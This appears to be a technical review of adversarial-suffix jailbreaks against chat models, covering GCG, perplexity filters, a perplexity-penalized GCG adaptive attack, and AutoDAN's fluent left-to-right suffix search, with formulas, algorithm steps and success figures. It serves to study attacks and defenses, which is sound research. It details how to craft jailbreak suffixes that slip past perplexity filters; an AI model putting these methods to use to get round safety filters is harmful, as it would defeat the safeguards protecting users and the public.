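# Perplexity-regularized GCG as an adaptive attack on perplexity filters

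## How suffix attacks and perplexity filters work

Perplexity-regularized GCG is a method for attacking a chat model protected by a perplexity filter. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds after such a request to make the model comply anyway. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., July 2023) introduced an automated way to find these suffixes, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The suffixes it finds mostly look like gibberish, so an obvious defense is to measure how improbable a prompt's text is and flag any prompt that scores too high. Two groups tested this defense, called a perplexity filter, within weeks of GCG's release.

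*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests an attacker who knows about the filter and adds a penalty for improbable text to the GCG search. Attack success fell sharply. Either the filter is strong or the search is weak, and to tell which, we need to know what the filter and the search each compute.

### What GCG minimizes

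The attacker leaves the request as it is and changes only the tokens that follow it. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and symbols that a language model reads and writes. In Zou and colleagues' attack, the search minimizes a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply with a short phrase agreeing to the request and restating it. They reason that a model that has begun by agreeing will probably carry on. The restatement matters because a suffix tuned only to produce the word "sure" might do so by changing the subject. The search doesn't target one specific harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would be of little use for the next request.

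Written out, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}$ is the agreeing opening, $H$ tokens long. The more probable the opening, the lower the loss.

Minimizing it is awkward because tokens are discrete. An attacker on an image model can nudge every pixel slightly in the right direction, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, even the number of ways to change a single token in a short suffix is too large to try them all. One GCG step gets around this as follows:

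1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This gives a rough linear estimate of how the loss would change if some other token stood there, and the most promising tokens at each position go on a shortlist.
2. Draw a random batch of candidates from the shortlists. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token swapped.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

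GCG repeats this step hundreds of times, using the gradient only to shortlist swaps and then choosing among them by their exact scores. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way but picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. When the task was to make the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact string, Zou and colleagues measured 88% success for GCG and only 25% for AutoPrompt. Suffixes they had optimized on open models also worked on commercial ones. With several suffixes to try per request, they succeeded on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but only 2% of those to Claude 2.

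Those models date from 2023. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) reappraised GCG in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* and found that its success rate falls as models get larger.

The loss does not favor readable text. The suffix appears in the formula only as the condition, to the right of the bar, so its own probability is never scored. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about GCG and a close relative. If a stray bracket lowers the loss slightly more than an English word does, the search keeps the bracket. Zou and colleagues did notice fragments that almost made sense, including one that roughly asked for the agreeing opening, and had the impression that such structure became more common when they optimized over several requests and models at once. The gibberish is therefore a by-product of the search,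 and GCG's output is poor evidence about whether fluent suffixes exist.

### Perplexity and the two filters

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

for a text of $t$ tokens. A perplexity of 90 means that the model gave the tokens, on (geometric) average, a probability of one in 90. Inside the brackets the unit is the nat, the natural-log unit of improbability: a token at 3 nats had a probability of about one in 20, and a token at 9 nats about one in 8,100.

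Jain and colleagues describe log perplexity as an average, but the first formula they print is a sum that isn't divided by length. Taken literally, it would make every long prompt look suspicious. Their formula for the filter does divide by the number of tokens, and is the one to use.

The basic perplexity filter scores the whole prompt and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The windowed filter cuts the prompt into short stretches, scores each one, and flags the prompt if any stretch is above the threshold. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by a suffix of 10 strange tokens at 9 nats each. The ordinary text lowers the average over all 40 tokens to 4.5 nats, an unremarkable perplexity of about 90. But a window that holds just the last 10 tokens averages 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100.

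Detection also depends on where the windows fall. Jain and colleagues describe contiguous chunks. If the ten strange tokens were split evenly between two chunks, each chunk would average 6 nats and have a perplexity of only about 400. A window that slides one token at a time would still cover all ten at once. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) slides a 10-token window this way, though it filters model responses instead of prompts. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes a way to identify individual adversarial tokens.

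The defender also has to choose the model that computes the probabilities. Jain and colleagues use the protected model itself, so they call the defense a "self-perplexity filter". Others use a small separate model such as GPT-2. Different models give the same text different scores, so a perplexity figure means little unless the model is named.

### The first tests, against an attacker who ignores the filter

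Jain and colleagues used GCG to optimize 20-token suffixes jointly on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, then tested them on those two models and three other open models of about the same size. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues built for their attack. For the basic filter, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in the same requests. To measure how often the filters flagged harmless prompts, they ran both on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for general helpfulness.

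| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attacks passing basic filter | Attacks passing windowed filter | Ordinary prompts passing basic filter | Ordinary prompts passing windowed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% | 0% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% | 0% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% | 0% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
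| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% | 0% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | | | | 93.7% | 91.1% |

Almost no attacks get past the filter, but the evidence that this mattered comes mainly from the first two rows. With no attack, Vicuna complied with about 5% of the requests and Guanaco with 31%, so the suffix increased compliance on these models and the filter reversed the increase. Falcon complied with 78% of requests without a suffix, more than the 70% it reached under attack. The attack hardly worked on ChatGLM and MPT even without the filter. The success figures are also generous, because Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, and such a reply can still be useless. Tan and colleagues found that a similar shortcut, judging a reply by how it begins, substantially overstates success compared with having a strong model judge the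 content.

The basic filter did as well as the windowed one here, as expected. AdvBench requests are a sentence long, so a 20-token suffix makes up a large share of the prompt, and the request does little to dilute the suffix's perplexity. The windowed filter has an advantage only when the attacker tries to make the attack look normal.

The right-hand columns show how often the filters wrongly flag ordinary instructions. The basic filter flags 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. On Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models that most needed protection, the windowed filter flags about 15% and 16%. Jain and colleagues call losing one benign query in ten "untenable" and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defenses instead of discarding them.

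Alon and Kamfonas (2023) reached a similar view in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They generated about 1,400 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. After they excluded prompts whose suffix was still GCG's initial row of exclamation marks, all scored above 200. They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, a far more varied collection than AlpacaEval, and some of these scored ten times higher than the attacks.

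Many of those outliers were very short, whereas adding a suffix makes a prompt long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. They judged it by the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the first. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone scored 87.2% on their test set, and the classifier scored 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, because those read like normal English. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of several defenses, a perplexity detector also missed fluent attacks, flagging none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds.

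### A threshold set by one extreme prompt

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of prompts, so it depends on a single prompt. Removing that prompt lowers the threshold, and adding one with higher perplexity raises it, for every user of the filter. Larger collections also tend to have higher maxima, so the threshold depends partly on how many requests the benchmark contains.

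The choice of collection matters more. By construction, no AdvBench request triggers the filter, but this is of little benefit because blocking a plainly harmful request would hurt nobody. The filter does harm when ordinary users are wrongly blocked, and AdvBench is a poor stand-in for their messier prompts. Zou and colleagues had a language model write its requests from a few examples, so they are tidy, uniform sentences to which language models tend to assign high probability.

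*Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers* (2024) applies the same rule with GPT-2 and gets a threshold of 175.57. This is just below the lowest perplexity among Alon and Kamfonas's GCG prompts, so it would catch them all. But Alon and Kamfonas found that the single threshold with the best F2 score on their own mix of prompts was 997, which would let roughly a tenth of GCG prompts pass.

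Most later work sets the threshold by choosing what share of ordinary prompts the filter may flag. *AutoDAN* (2023) uses a threshold of 884, which 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts exceed. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) also accepts 10%, calibrated on 5,000 opening messages from real conversations, which gives thresholds from 245 for Mistral-7B to 536 for Qwen2.5-7B. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lets its windowed filter flag only 1% of 805 general instructions, but found that this rate did not carry over to other sets of harmless prompts. With the AdvBench maximum, the defender learns the false-positive rate only after setting the threshold, and it ranged from about 3% to 16% depending on the model and the filter.

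### Why the attacker has to know about the filter

GCG predates the filter, so the tests above used an attack that was not designed to evade it. They show that gibberish is detectable. Researchers working on image classifiers had already learned that such results are weak evidence that a defense is robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defense is fully specified, knowing how it works. The setting is usually white-box, meaning that the attacker can see the model and the defense in full.

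In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) base the case for adaptive attacks on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume the adversary knows the system and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. They call surviving a non-adaptive attack "necessary but not sufficient". A perplexity threshold is a poor secret because anyone who can send prompts and see which ones are rejected can estimate it. Zou and colleagues remarked that detectors in computer vision "universally failed" because attackers targeted the detector and the model together.

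Jain and colleagues ran a white-box test but thought that standard too high for language models. They preferred to judge defenses in a gray-box setting, where the attacker cannot see the parameters of the model or the filter. They argue that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals by further training and doesn't need a suffix. They also wanted to limit the attacker to 513,000 model evaluations, the number they attribute to Zou and colleagues. They reasoned that GCG already takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image models, so a defense that multiplies that computation is worthwhile.

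That point about practical value is fair, but it holds only until someone finds an attack that needs less computation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* for setting no artificial limit on computation instead. They add that running GCG unchanged against a new defense does not count as an adaptive test. Their attacks broke 12 published defenses, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the defenses had originally reported rates near zero.

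The defenders tried an adaptive attack themselves, but that doesn't settle the matter either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses whose designers had also tried adaptive attacks. The designers' attacks had failed because they were weak.

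## The perplexity penalty and what Jain et al. measured

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can build it into the search. Jain and colleagues did this by changing the number that GCG minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The target loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$, is GCG's ordinary loss, which falls as the agreeing opening becomes more likely. The perplexity loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$, is the log perplexity of the text, which falls as the text becomes more probable. The request comes first and is fixed, so the search can lower the perplexity loss only by changing the suffix. Because the filter takes its probabilities from the protected model, a white-box attacker can compute this loss exactly. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each loss counts. GCG runs as usual, except that it ranks suffixes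 by the weighted sum of the two losses.

At α = 0 the perplexity loss drops out and the attack is ordinary GCG. At α = 1 the target loss drops out, so the suffix is optimized only to be a probable continuation of the request. Such a suffix should pass a perplexity filter easily, but it isn't optimized to make the model comply.

Between these extremes, the search trades one loss against the other. Suppose swapping one token lowers the target loss by 0.5 and raises the perplexity loss by 6. At α = 0.05, the total changes by 0.95 × (−0.5) + 0.05 × 6 = −0.175, so the search keeps the swap. At α = 0.1, the change is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 6 = +0.15, so the search rejects it. The two effects cancel at α = 1/13, or about 0.077. In general, a swap lowers the total only if it reduces the target loss by more than α/(1 − α) for each unit it adds to the perplexity loss. That threshold is 1/19 at α = 0.05,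 1/9 at 0.1, 1/4 at 0.2 and 1.5 at 0.6.

Whether a rise of 6 is large depends on how the attacker computes the perplexity loss. If the loss is a total over the tokens, replacing a token at 3 nats with one at 9 nats raises it by 6 (ignoring the effect on later tokens). If it is an average over a 20-token suffix, the same replacement raises it by only 0.3, and the search would accept the swap at either weight. Jain and colleagues' description of log perplexity doesn't match their first formula, so it is unclear which they used, and a given α in their experiment may have a quite different effect in another implementation.

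### Success and detection as the penalty grows

Jain and colleagues tested α values of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. They optimized 20-token suffixes for 500 steps on Vicuna and Guanaco, and measured success on 100 AdvBench examples. Their budget of 513,000 model evaluations is consistent with 500 steps on two models at 513 evaluations per step, one for the gradient and 512 for the candidates. If so, the penalized attack used no more computation than ordinary GCG, although its objective was harder to optimize.

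As α grows, the attack's success rate drops steeply from the high rates of ordinary GCG and soon falls below that of the request with no suffix. The suffixes become harder to detect, though. At α = 0.1, nearly all attacks pass the basic filter, but only about 20% pass the windowed one.

At α = 0.1, the penalized attack succeeded 32% of the time. If nearly all attacks pass the basic filter, nearly all the successful ones must pass it too, so the success rate with the filter can't have been much below 32%. The bare request succeeded only 18% of the time on average (5% on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco). The penalized attack therefore still beat the bare request with the basic filter in place, and the case for a strong defense rests on the windowed filter.

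The penalty isn't a good match for the windowed filter, though. The perplexity loss measures the text as a whole, whereas the windowed filter flags a prompt based on its worst stretch. A suffix can therefore have a decent overall score and still be flagged for a few very strange tokens in a row. Also, once a suffix is below the filter's threshold, making the text more probable doesn't help the attacker, but the penalty keeps rewarding it even when this worsens the target loss. Jain and colleagues designed their attack with perplexity filtering in mind, but it was less well adapted to the windowed filter, which stopped it.

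The drop below the bare-request rate is also somewhat suspect. An attacker whose suffix makes compliance less likely can delete the suffix, and the bare request is certain to pass these filters. The drop is therefore evidence that the search was poor, and only weak evidence about whether an effective, low-perplexity suffix exists.

### Shorter suffixes did better

Jain and colleagues also varied the suffix length while keeping α at 0.1. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

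| Suffix length | Attack success | Attacks passing the 10-token window | Possible filtered success rate | Filtered success rate if passing and succeeding were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 0–17% | about 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 0–32% | about 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 0–27% | about 9% |

Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate by 20 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of attacks that passed the filter. The sharp fall in success was therefore partly due to keeping the suffix at 20 tokens, which Zou and colleagues had used for attacks with no filter to evade. An attacker who knows about the filter would try several lengths and keep the best.

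Part of the explanation is how the suffix lines up with the chunks. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one 10-token chunk, wherever the boundaries fall. A shorter suffix can share a chunk with ordinary words from the request, which lower the chunk's average. The 5-token suffix should therefore have passed most often, but it didn't. Perhaps the search had to choose stranger tokens because it had only five positions to fill. Jain and colleagues also tried windows of 2, 5, 15 and 20 tokens and concluded that the filter's success depends heavily on the lengths of both the attack and the window.

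The attack did worse with 20 tokens than with 10, which is odd. The longer length allows far more possible suffixes, so a thorough search should lose little and would usually gain. Jain and colleagues give a likely reason elsewhere in their discussion. GCG tries a fixed number of candidates, and each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, so the search covers a smaller share of them. This explanation fits the numbers, and it implies that the 20-token result reflects how much GCG can achieve in 500 steps when it has more suffixes to search.

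### Separate rates and averaged models

A defender needs to know how many attacks both pass the filter and succeed. Jain and colleagues report the two rates separately, which isn't enough to determine this number. At 10 tokens, 52% of attacks succeed and 32% pass. The filtered success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if none of the attacks that pass succeed, to 32%, if all of them do.

The 17% estimate assumes that passing the filter and succeeding at the attack are independent, and there is no good reason to assume this. The two losses conflict, so the suffixes that pass may well be the ones that reduced the target loss least, which would put the true rate below 17%. But some requests may be easy to attack with almost any suffix, including an inconspicuous one, which would push the rate up. *AutoDAN* repeats the penalized attack and counts joint successes directly.

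Bare requests always pass the filter and succeed 18% of the time on average. The 20-token attack could have succeeded at most 17% of the time against the windowed filter, so on average it was no better than sending the request alone. The 10-token attack could have been anywhere from far worse than the bare request to nearly twice as good, and the published figures can't narrow that range.

The averages also obscure how the attack affected each model, because the two models had such different compliance rates without it. An average success rate of 32% could mean 33% on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, in which case the attack raised compliance more than sixfold on Vicuna and had no effect on Guanaco. It could also mean 5% on Vicuna and 59% on Guanaco, in which case the attack raised compliance only on Guanaco. A developer deciding whether to rely on the filter would want to know which, especially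 since Vicuna refuses more often without the attack.

The sample is also small. With 100 requests, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 32% is about plus or minus nine points for one model, not counting the randomness of any single run of the search. The difference between 32% at 20 tokens and 34% at 5 tokens is therefore too small to be meaningful. The rise to 52% at 10 tokens is harder to explain by the choice of requests.

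### What counted as success

All these rates depend on matching refusal phrases, which can count useless replies as successes. It can also count successful attacks as failures. Besides apologies, Jain and colleagues' list of 29 phrases includes "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "As an", and a match anywhere in the reply counts as a refusal. A reply that answers the request in full and then says the act is illegal therefore counts as a failure.

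*AutoDAN* checks this kind of scoring against human judgment. Two of its authors labeled 600 replies by hand, counting a success only if the model engaged with the request, stayed on topic and produced something harmful. On Vicuna-7B, the success rate was 97.0% by phrase matching and 85.8% by human labels, which the paper describes as an overstatement of about 10%. On GPT-4, the rates were 23.5% and 10.5%. That gap is similar in percentage points, but the phrase-matching rate is more than double the human one. Penalized GCG succeeds around a third of the time, so an error of that many percentage points would matter more for it than for ordinary GCG.

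It would be a mistake simply to take ten points off the figures of Jain and colleagues, however. The replies in that check came from AutoDAN's readable suffixes, and the matching used a shorter list of phrases and looked only at the start of the reply. Gibberish suffixes may produce more useless replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran ordinary GCG on 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. For Vicuna-7B they found the following:

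| Scoring method | Bare request | GCG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 4% | 36% | 32 points |
| Language model grading refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | 24% | 34% | 10 points |

GCG triples Vicuna's compliance when phrase matching scores the responses, but adds five successes in 50 requests when the language model grades them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong, and nobody had checked this grader against human labels. Still, both alternatives give ordinary GCG a success rate far below 90%.

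Jain and colleagues measured 5% for bare requests to Vicuna-7B, while Nguyen and colleagues measured 30% with the same kind of scoring. Different requests, phrase lists and sampling settings could all have contributed. Because the baseline differed by 25 percentage points between two studies of nominally the same model, small differences between an attack and its baseline deserve little weight.

The scoring could also distort the trend across the α sweep. If gibberish prompts produce more nonsense replies than readable ones do, phrase matching exaggerates success most at α = 0 and less as α grows. Some of the apparent drop in success would then come from fewer nonsense replies being counted as successes. Checking this would require rescoring the original replies, since the published rates alone are not enough.

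More recent work has largely stopped using phrase matching. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) finds that phrase matching correlates poorly with human judgments of success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy for compliance and compares six replacements on human-labeled replies. The best of them, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies, including some replies produced by GCG attacks.

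### Weak optimizers and the price of an attack

Jain and colleagues conclude only that the filter holds against "currently available optimizers", and they say the optimizers' weakness may or may not last. They contrast text with images, where simple optimizers quickly defeat complicated defenses.

Because an image's variables are continuous, an attacker can make changes small enough to improve one objective without much harm to another. Tokens are discrete, so a swap that improves the target loss may greatly increase the perplexity loss. A suffix also has far fewer variables to adjust, with only 20 positions in a 20-token suffix compared with about 150,000 values in a 224 by 224 color image. Jain et al. suggest that text may offer too few degrees of freedom to satisfy a complicated objective. If they are right, the difficulty is partly inherent in the problem, and a better optimizer would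 face it too.

Jain and colleagues' other experiments show that the same optimizer can be powerful when it can use any tokens. They also tested a paraphraser as a defense, a model that rewords each prompt before the protected model reads it. With white-box access, GCG found a long string of gibberish that made a paraphraser return a chosen 10-token adversarial string exactly. A perplexity filter in front of the paraphraser would presumably have flagged the gibberish. They remark that existing optimizers seem able to attack the paraphraser in a way they could not attack the perplexity filter.

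Another of Jain et al.'s adaptive attacks was clearly weak. It targeted a defense that splits the prompt into smaller tokens than usual, and it used suffixes of single characters separated by spaces. At the splitting rate that worked best for the defense, this attack succeeded on 11% of requests to Vicuna, no better than using no suffix. Ordinary GCG suffixes, which ignored the defense, succeeded on 52%. Because the adaptive attack did worse than a non-adaptive one, its low success rate is not evidence that the defense is robust, and the penalized attack comes from the same early round of attempts.

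The contrast with images is also relevant to Jain and colleagues' preference for limiting the attacker's computation. Research on images usually limits how far the attacker may change the picture. That limit has no obvious equivalent for a suffix, which can be any string, but every attacker needs computation. Jain and colleagues ask whether it can be proven that breaking a given defense takes a minimum amount of computation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) takes up part of the idea by reporting how many floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, attacks use.

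Limiting the attacker's computation is fair, but the limit Jain and colleagues chose is not very high. *AutoDAN* reports that one GCG step against Vicuna-7B takes about 4.4 seconds on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor, so 500 steps for one request take about 37 minutes. Optimizing over many requests and several models takes much longer, and Jain and colleagues mention hours on multiple processors. But an attacker can reuse a suffix that works across requests and models until someone blocks it, so the computation per harmful reply becomes small.

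An attacker can also use less compute by sending the same plain request repeatedly, and a perplexity filter that lets the request through once will let it through every time. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 unchanged AdvBench requests on Llama 2, which had refused all of them when asked once. They sampled 100 replies to each at an ordinary sampling setting, and the language model grader marked at least one reply as successful for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because a single grading mistake among the 100 replies is enough to count a request as a success.

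Jain and colleagues treat the quality of text optimizers as the main open question. They write that a much stronger optimizer would put language models in a position more like that of image classifiers, where defenses of this kind fail. Their experiment doesn't rule out such an optimizer, because it tried only one search method, which starts with a suffix of fixed length and swaps its tokens one at a time.

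## How AutoDAN and BEAST search for fluent suffixes

Jain and colleagues left open whether a better search would defeat the filter. AutoDAN (2023) and BEAST (2024) both generate a suffix from left to right instead of swapping tokens in a string of fixed length. On small open models, both found suffixes that passed a perplexity filter and still made the model comply.

### Why token swapping and fluency conflict

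*AutoDAN* (Zhu et al.) explains why a perplexity penalty does so little for GCG. Changing a token early in a sentence can change the meaning of everything after it, so a swap affects the probability of the new token and of every token that follows. For example, "Los Angeles" might read just as well as "New York" in a suffix, but a search that swaps one token at a time has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", and the penalty counts against both.

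The attacker also has much more freedom at some positions than at others. In Zhu and colleagues' example, many tokens can follow "by", so the attacker can pick the readable one that helps the attack most. After "by inject", almost the only readable choice is "ing", even though another token might help the attack more.

GCG makes this harder because it shortlists candidate tokens using the gradient of the target loss, which doesn't measure readability. Suppose 32 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 would read naturally at some position, and the shortlist holds 250. If the gradient is unrelated to readability, the shortlist will contain no readable token nearly four times in five. A penalty applied when GCG later ranks the candidates can then only favor the least unreadable of them. Zhu and colleagues give an example of one position where almost all of the gradient's top candidates were unreadable.

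Using the gradient of the penalized objective to choose the shortlist would probably help only in part. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) described the problem in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, a few months before GCG appeared. Their method also swaps tokens one at a time, to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. The gradient at a token reflects how the token affects the text after it, but not how likely the token is to follow the text before it, so the gradient of the text's log probability is zero at the last position. For the output tokens, they solved this by reading the exact probabilities from the model.

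Jones and colleagues had also added log perplexity to their objective, and sometimes fixed the opening words by hand, because their prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, were often gibberish. This gave some readable prompts, but they were very short. Zhu and colleagues say these prompts had at most three tokens, too few to jailbreak a chat model, although Jones and colleagues had searched for prompts of two to eight tokens.

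### How AutoDAN chooses each token

AutoDAN starts with no suffix and adds one token at a time. Because the new token always comes last, a single run of the model gives the exact probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position. No later suffix tokens exist yet, so the choice can't spoil them. For each position, AutoDAN works as follows:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary by combining its log probability with the gradient of the attack objective, and shortlist the best.
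2. Run the model on each shortlisted token to find exactly how likely it makes the agreeing opening, and rank the tokens by a combination of this and their log probability.
3. Draw a token from the ranking, favoring the high scorers. Repeat until the same token comes out on top twice, then fix the token and move to the next position.

The score in the second step is

$$s(v) = w\,\log p(x^{\star} \mid c, v) + \log p(v \mid c)$$

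where $v$ is the candidate token, $c$ is the request and the suffix so far, $x^{\star}$ is the agreeing opening, and $w$ sets how much the attack counts.

Adding the two terms also accounts for how many tokens fit at each position. Suppose one candidate's attack term is 2 points better than another's. Where many tokens fit, the first candidate might have a probability of 5% and the second 10%, a difference of only 0.7 in log probability, so the first scores higher overall. Where only one token fits, the probabilities might be 0.1% and 97%, a difference of 6.9, so the second, more readable candidate scores higher. The attack therefore steers the text mostly at positions where doing so reduces fluency only slightly.

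AutoDAN needs about four of these steps per token, and each takes about as much computation as a GCG step. On Vicuna-7B, it usually reached its highest success rate within 50 tokens, or about 200 steps. The suffixes often set the request in a fictional scene or specified a particular format, as human-written jailbreaks do, although the search used no examples of them.

Zhu and colleagues tested part of their explanation by removing one objective from one step at a time. When they ignored readability in the shortlist but kept it in the ranking, the suffixes' perplexity rose above 100. When they ignored the attack objective in either step, the success rate fell almost to zero. They ran each setting only twice, on one model, but the result supports the idea that readability has to influence the shortlist as well as the ranking. The test doesn't show whether writing the suffix from left to right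 is necessary, since every version did that.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* provides some evidence on this from GCG, which swaps tokens instead of writing the suffix from left to right. Of several ways to adapt GCG to a filter, the best was to sample only from swaps that pass the filter, so that fluency also affects which candidates are chosen.

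### Another method called AutoDAN

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the name AutoDAN for an unrelated method in *Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*. The method is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of prompts and recombines the most successful. First, a language model rewords a human-written jailbreak prompt into many versions. The algorithm then exchanges sentences between the versions and replaces words with near-synonyms that have done well in other prompts. The objective contains no perplexity term. The prompts are fluent because they begin as fluent text and the changes mostly keep them fluent.

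Liu and colleagues tested the method against a filter whose threshold was set from AdvBench. On Vicuna-7B, the method succeeded on 97.7% of requests with or without the filter, while the filter cut ordinary GCG's success rate from 97.1% to 39.2%. This was further evidence that effective, low-perplexity prompts exist, but the method started from a human-written jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues' method finds its wording from scratch, so it is the closer comparison with penalized GCG. Below, "AutoDAN" means only Zhu and colleagues' left-to-right method.

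### Penalized GCG against AutoDAN

Zhu and colleagues ran penalized GCG, which they call GCG-reg, with the same penalty weight (0.1) and suffix length (20 tokens) as Jain and colleagues. They applied the penalty only in the ranking step. For the main comparison, they optimized each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests together and tested it on the next 25. They averaged the results over five runs.

The filter used Vicuna-13B to measure the perplexity of the suffix alone, given the request before it. This prevents ordinary words in the request from diluting a strange suffix, though a real defender wouldn't know where the suffix begins. The threshold was 884, set to flag 10% of user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots. On unseen requests, they found:

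| Model | Bare request | Penalized GCG, no filter | Penalized GCG, filtered success | AutoDAN, filtered success | Suffix perplexity, penalized GCG | Suffix perplexity, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 86.9% | 21.1% | 88.0% | 1,143 | 12 |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 87.2% | 69.6% | 89.3% | 287 | 42 |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 94.0% | 78.7% | 95.5% | 484 | 63 |

Ordinary GCG succeeded on at least 96% of requests without the filter and none with it. The filter did not change AutoDAN's success rate on any of the three models.

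Compliance with the bare requests is the baseline for measuring how much each attack added. On Guanaco, penalized GCG raised compliance by about 42 percentage points despite the filter, so even this simple adaptive attack was a serious threat. It added 17 points on Vicuna, which gives the most informative comparison because it refused nearly every bare request. On Pythia it added nothing, because the model already complied with 84% of the requests, and even AutoDAN added only about 12 points.

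The gap between the two attacks is also widest on Vicuna, but the figure for penalized GCG is rough. Each run produces one suffix for all 25 requests, and that suffix tends to pass the filter for most of them or for hardly any. The filtered rate is about four-fifths of the unfiltered rate on Guanaco and Pythia, but only about a quarter on Vicuna, which is close to what we would expect if one of the five suffixes had passed. If one more had passed on Vicuna, filtered success could have been around 17 points higher.

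Both studies found that penalized GCG struggles to jailbreak Vicuna with suffixes that pass the filter, but the attack failed in different ways. In Jain and colleagues' study, it succeeded only 32% of the time at this weight and length, averaged over Vicuna and Guanaco, before any filter. In Zhu and colleagues' study, it succeeded on about 87% of requests on each model, but its suffixes for Vicuna were too improbable to pass reliably. Zhu and colleagues' implementation may have penalized improbable text less at the same nominal weight. They also used a newer version of Vicuna and looked for refusal phrases only at the start of the reply.

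Zhu and colleagues also plotted runs with other weights, and none matched AutoDAN on both success and perplexity. But their procedure put penalized GCG at a disadvantage. Each run produces many intermediate suffixes, and they kept the one with the highest success on the training requests without checking whether it would pass the filter. An attacker who knew the threshold would keep the most successful suffix that passes. This would change little for AutoDAN, whose suffixes pass anyway, but it could have helped penalized GCG. The 20-token limit was another handicap, since Jain and colleagues had done better with 10 tokens and AutoDAN could write as many as it needed.

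Penalized GCG succeeded more often when its suffix had to work on only one request. When Zhu and colleagues optimized suffixes on single requests, the attack passed the filter and succeeded on the request used for the search in 60% of runs on each of Vicuna and Guanaco (presumably three of five) and in every run on Pythia. AutoDAN succeeded in all five runs on each model. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request doesn't need a suffix that generalizes, so the 21.1% on unseen requests understates how well penalized GCG could work for them.

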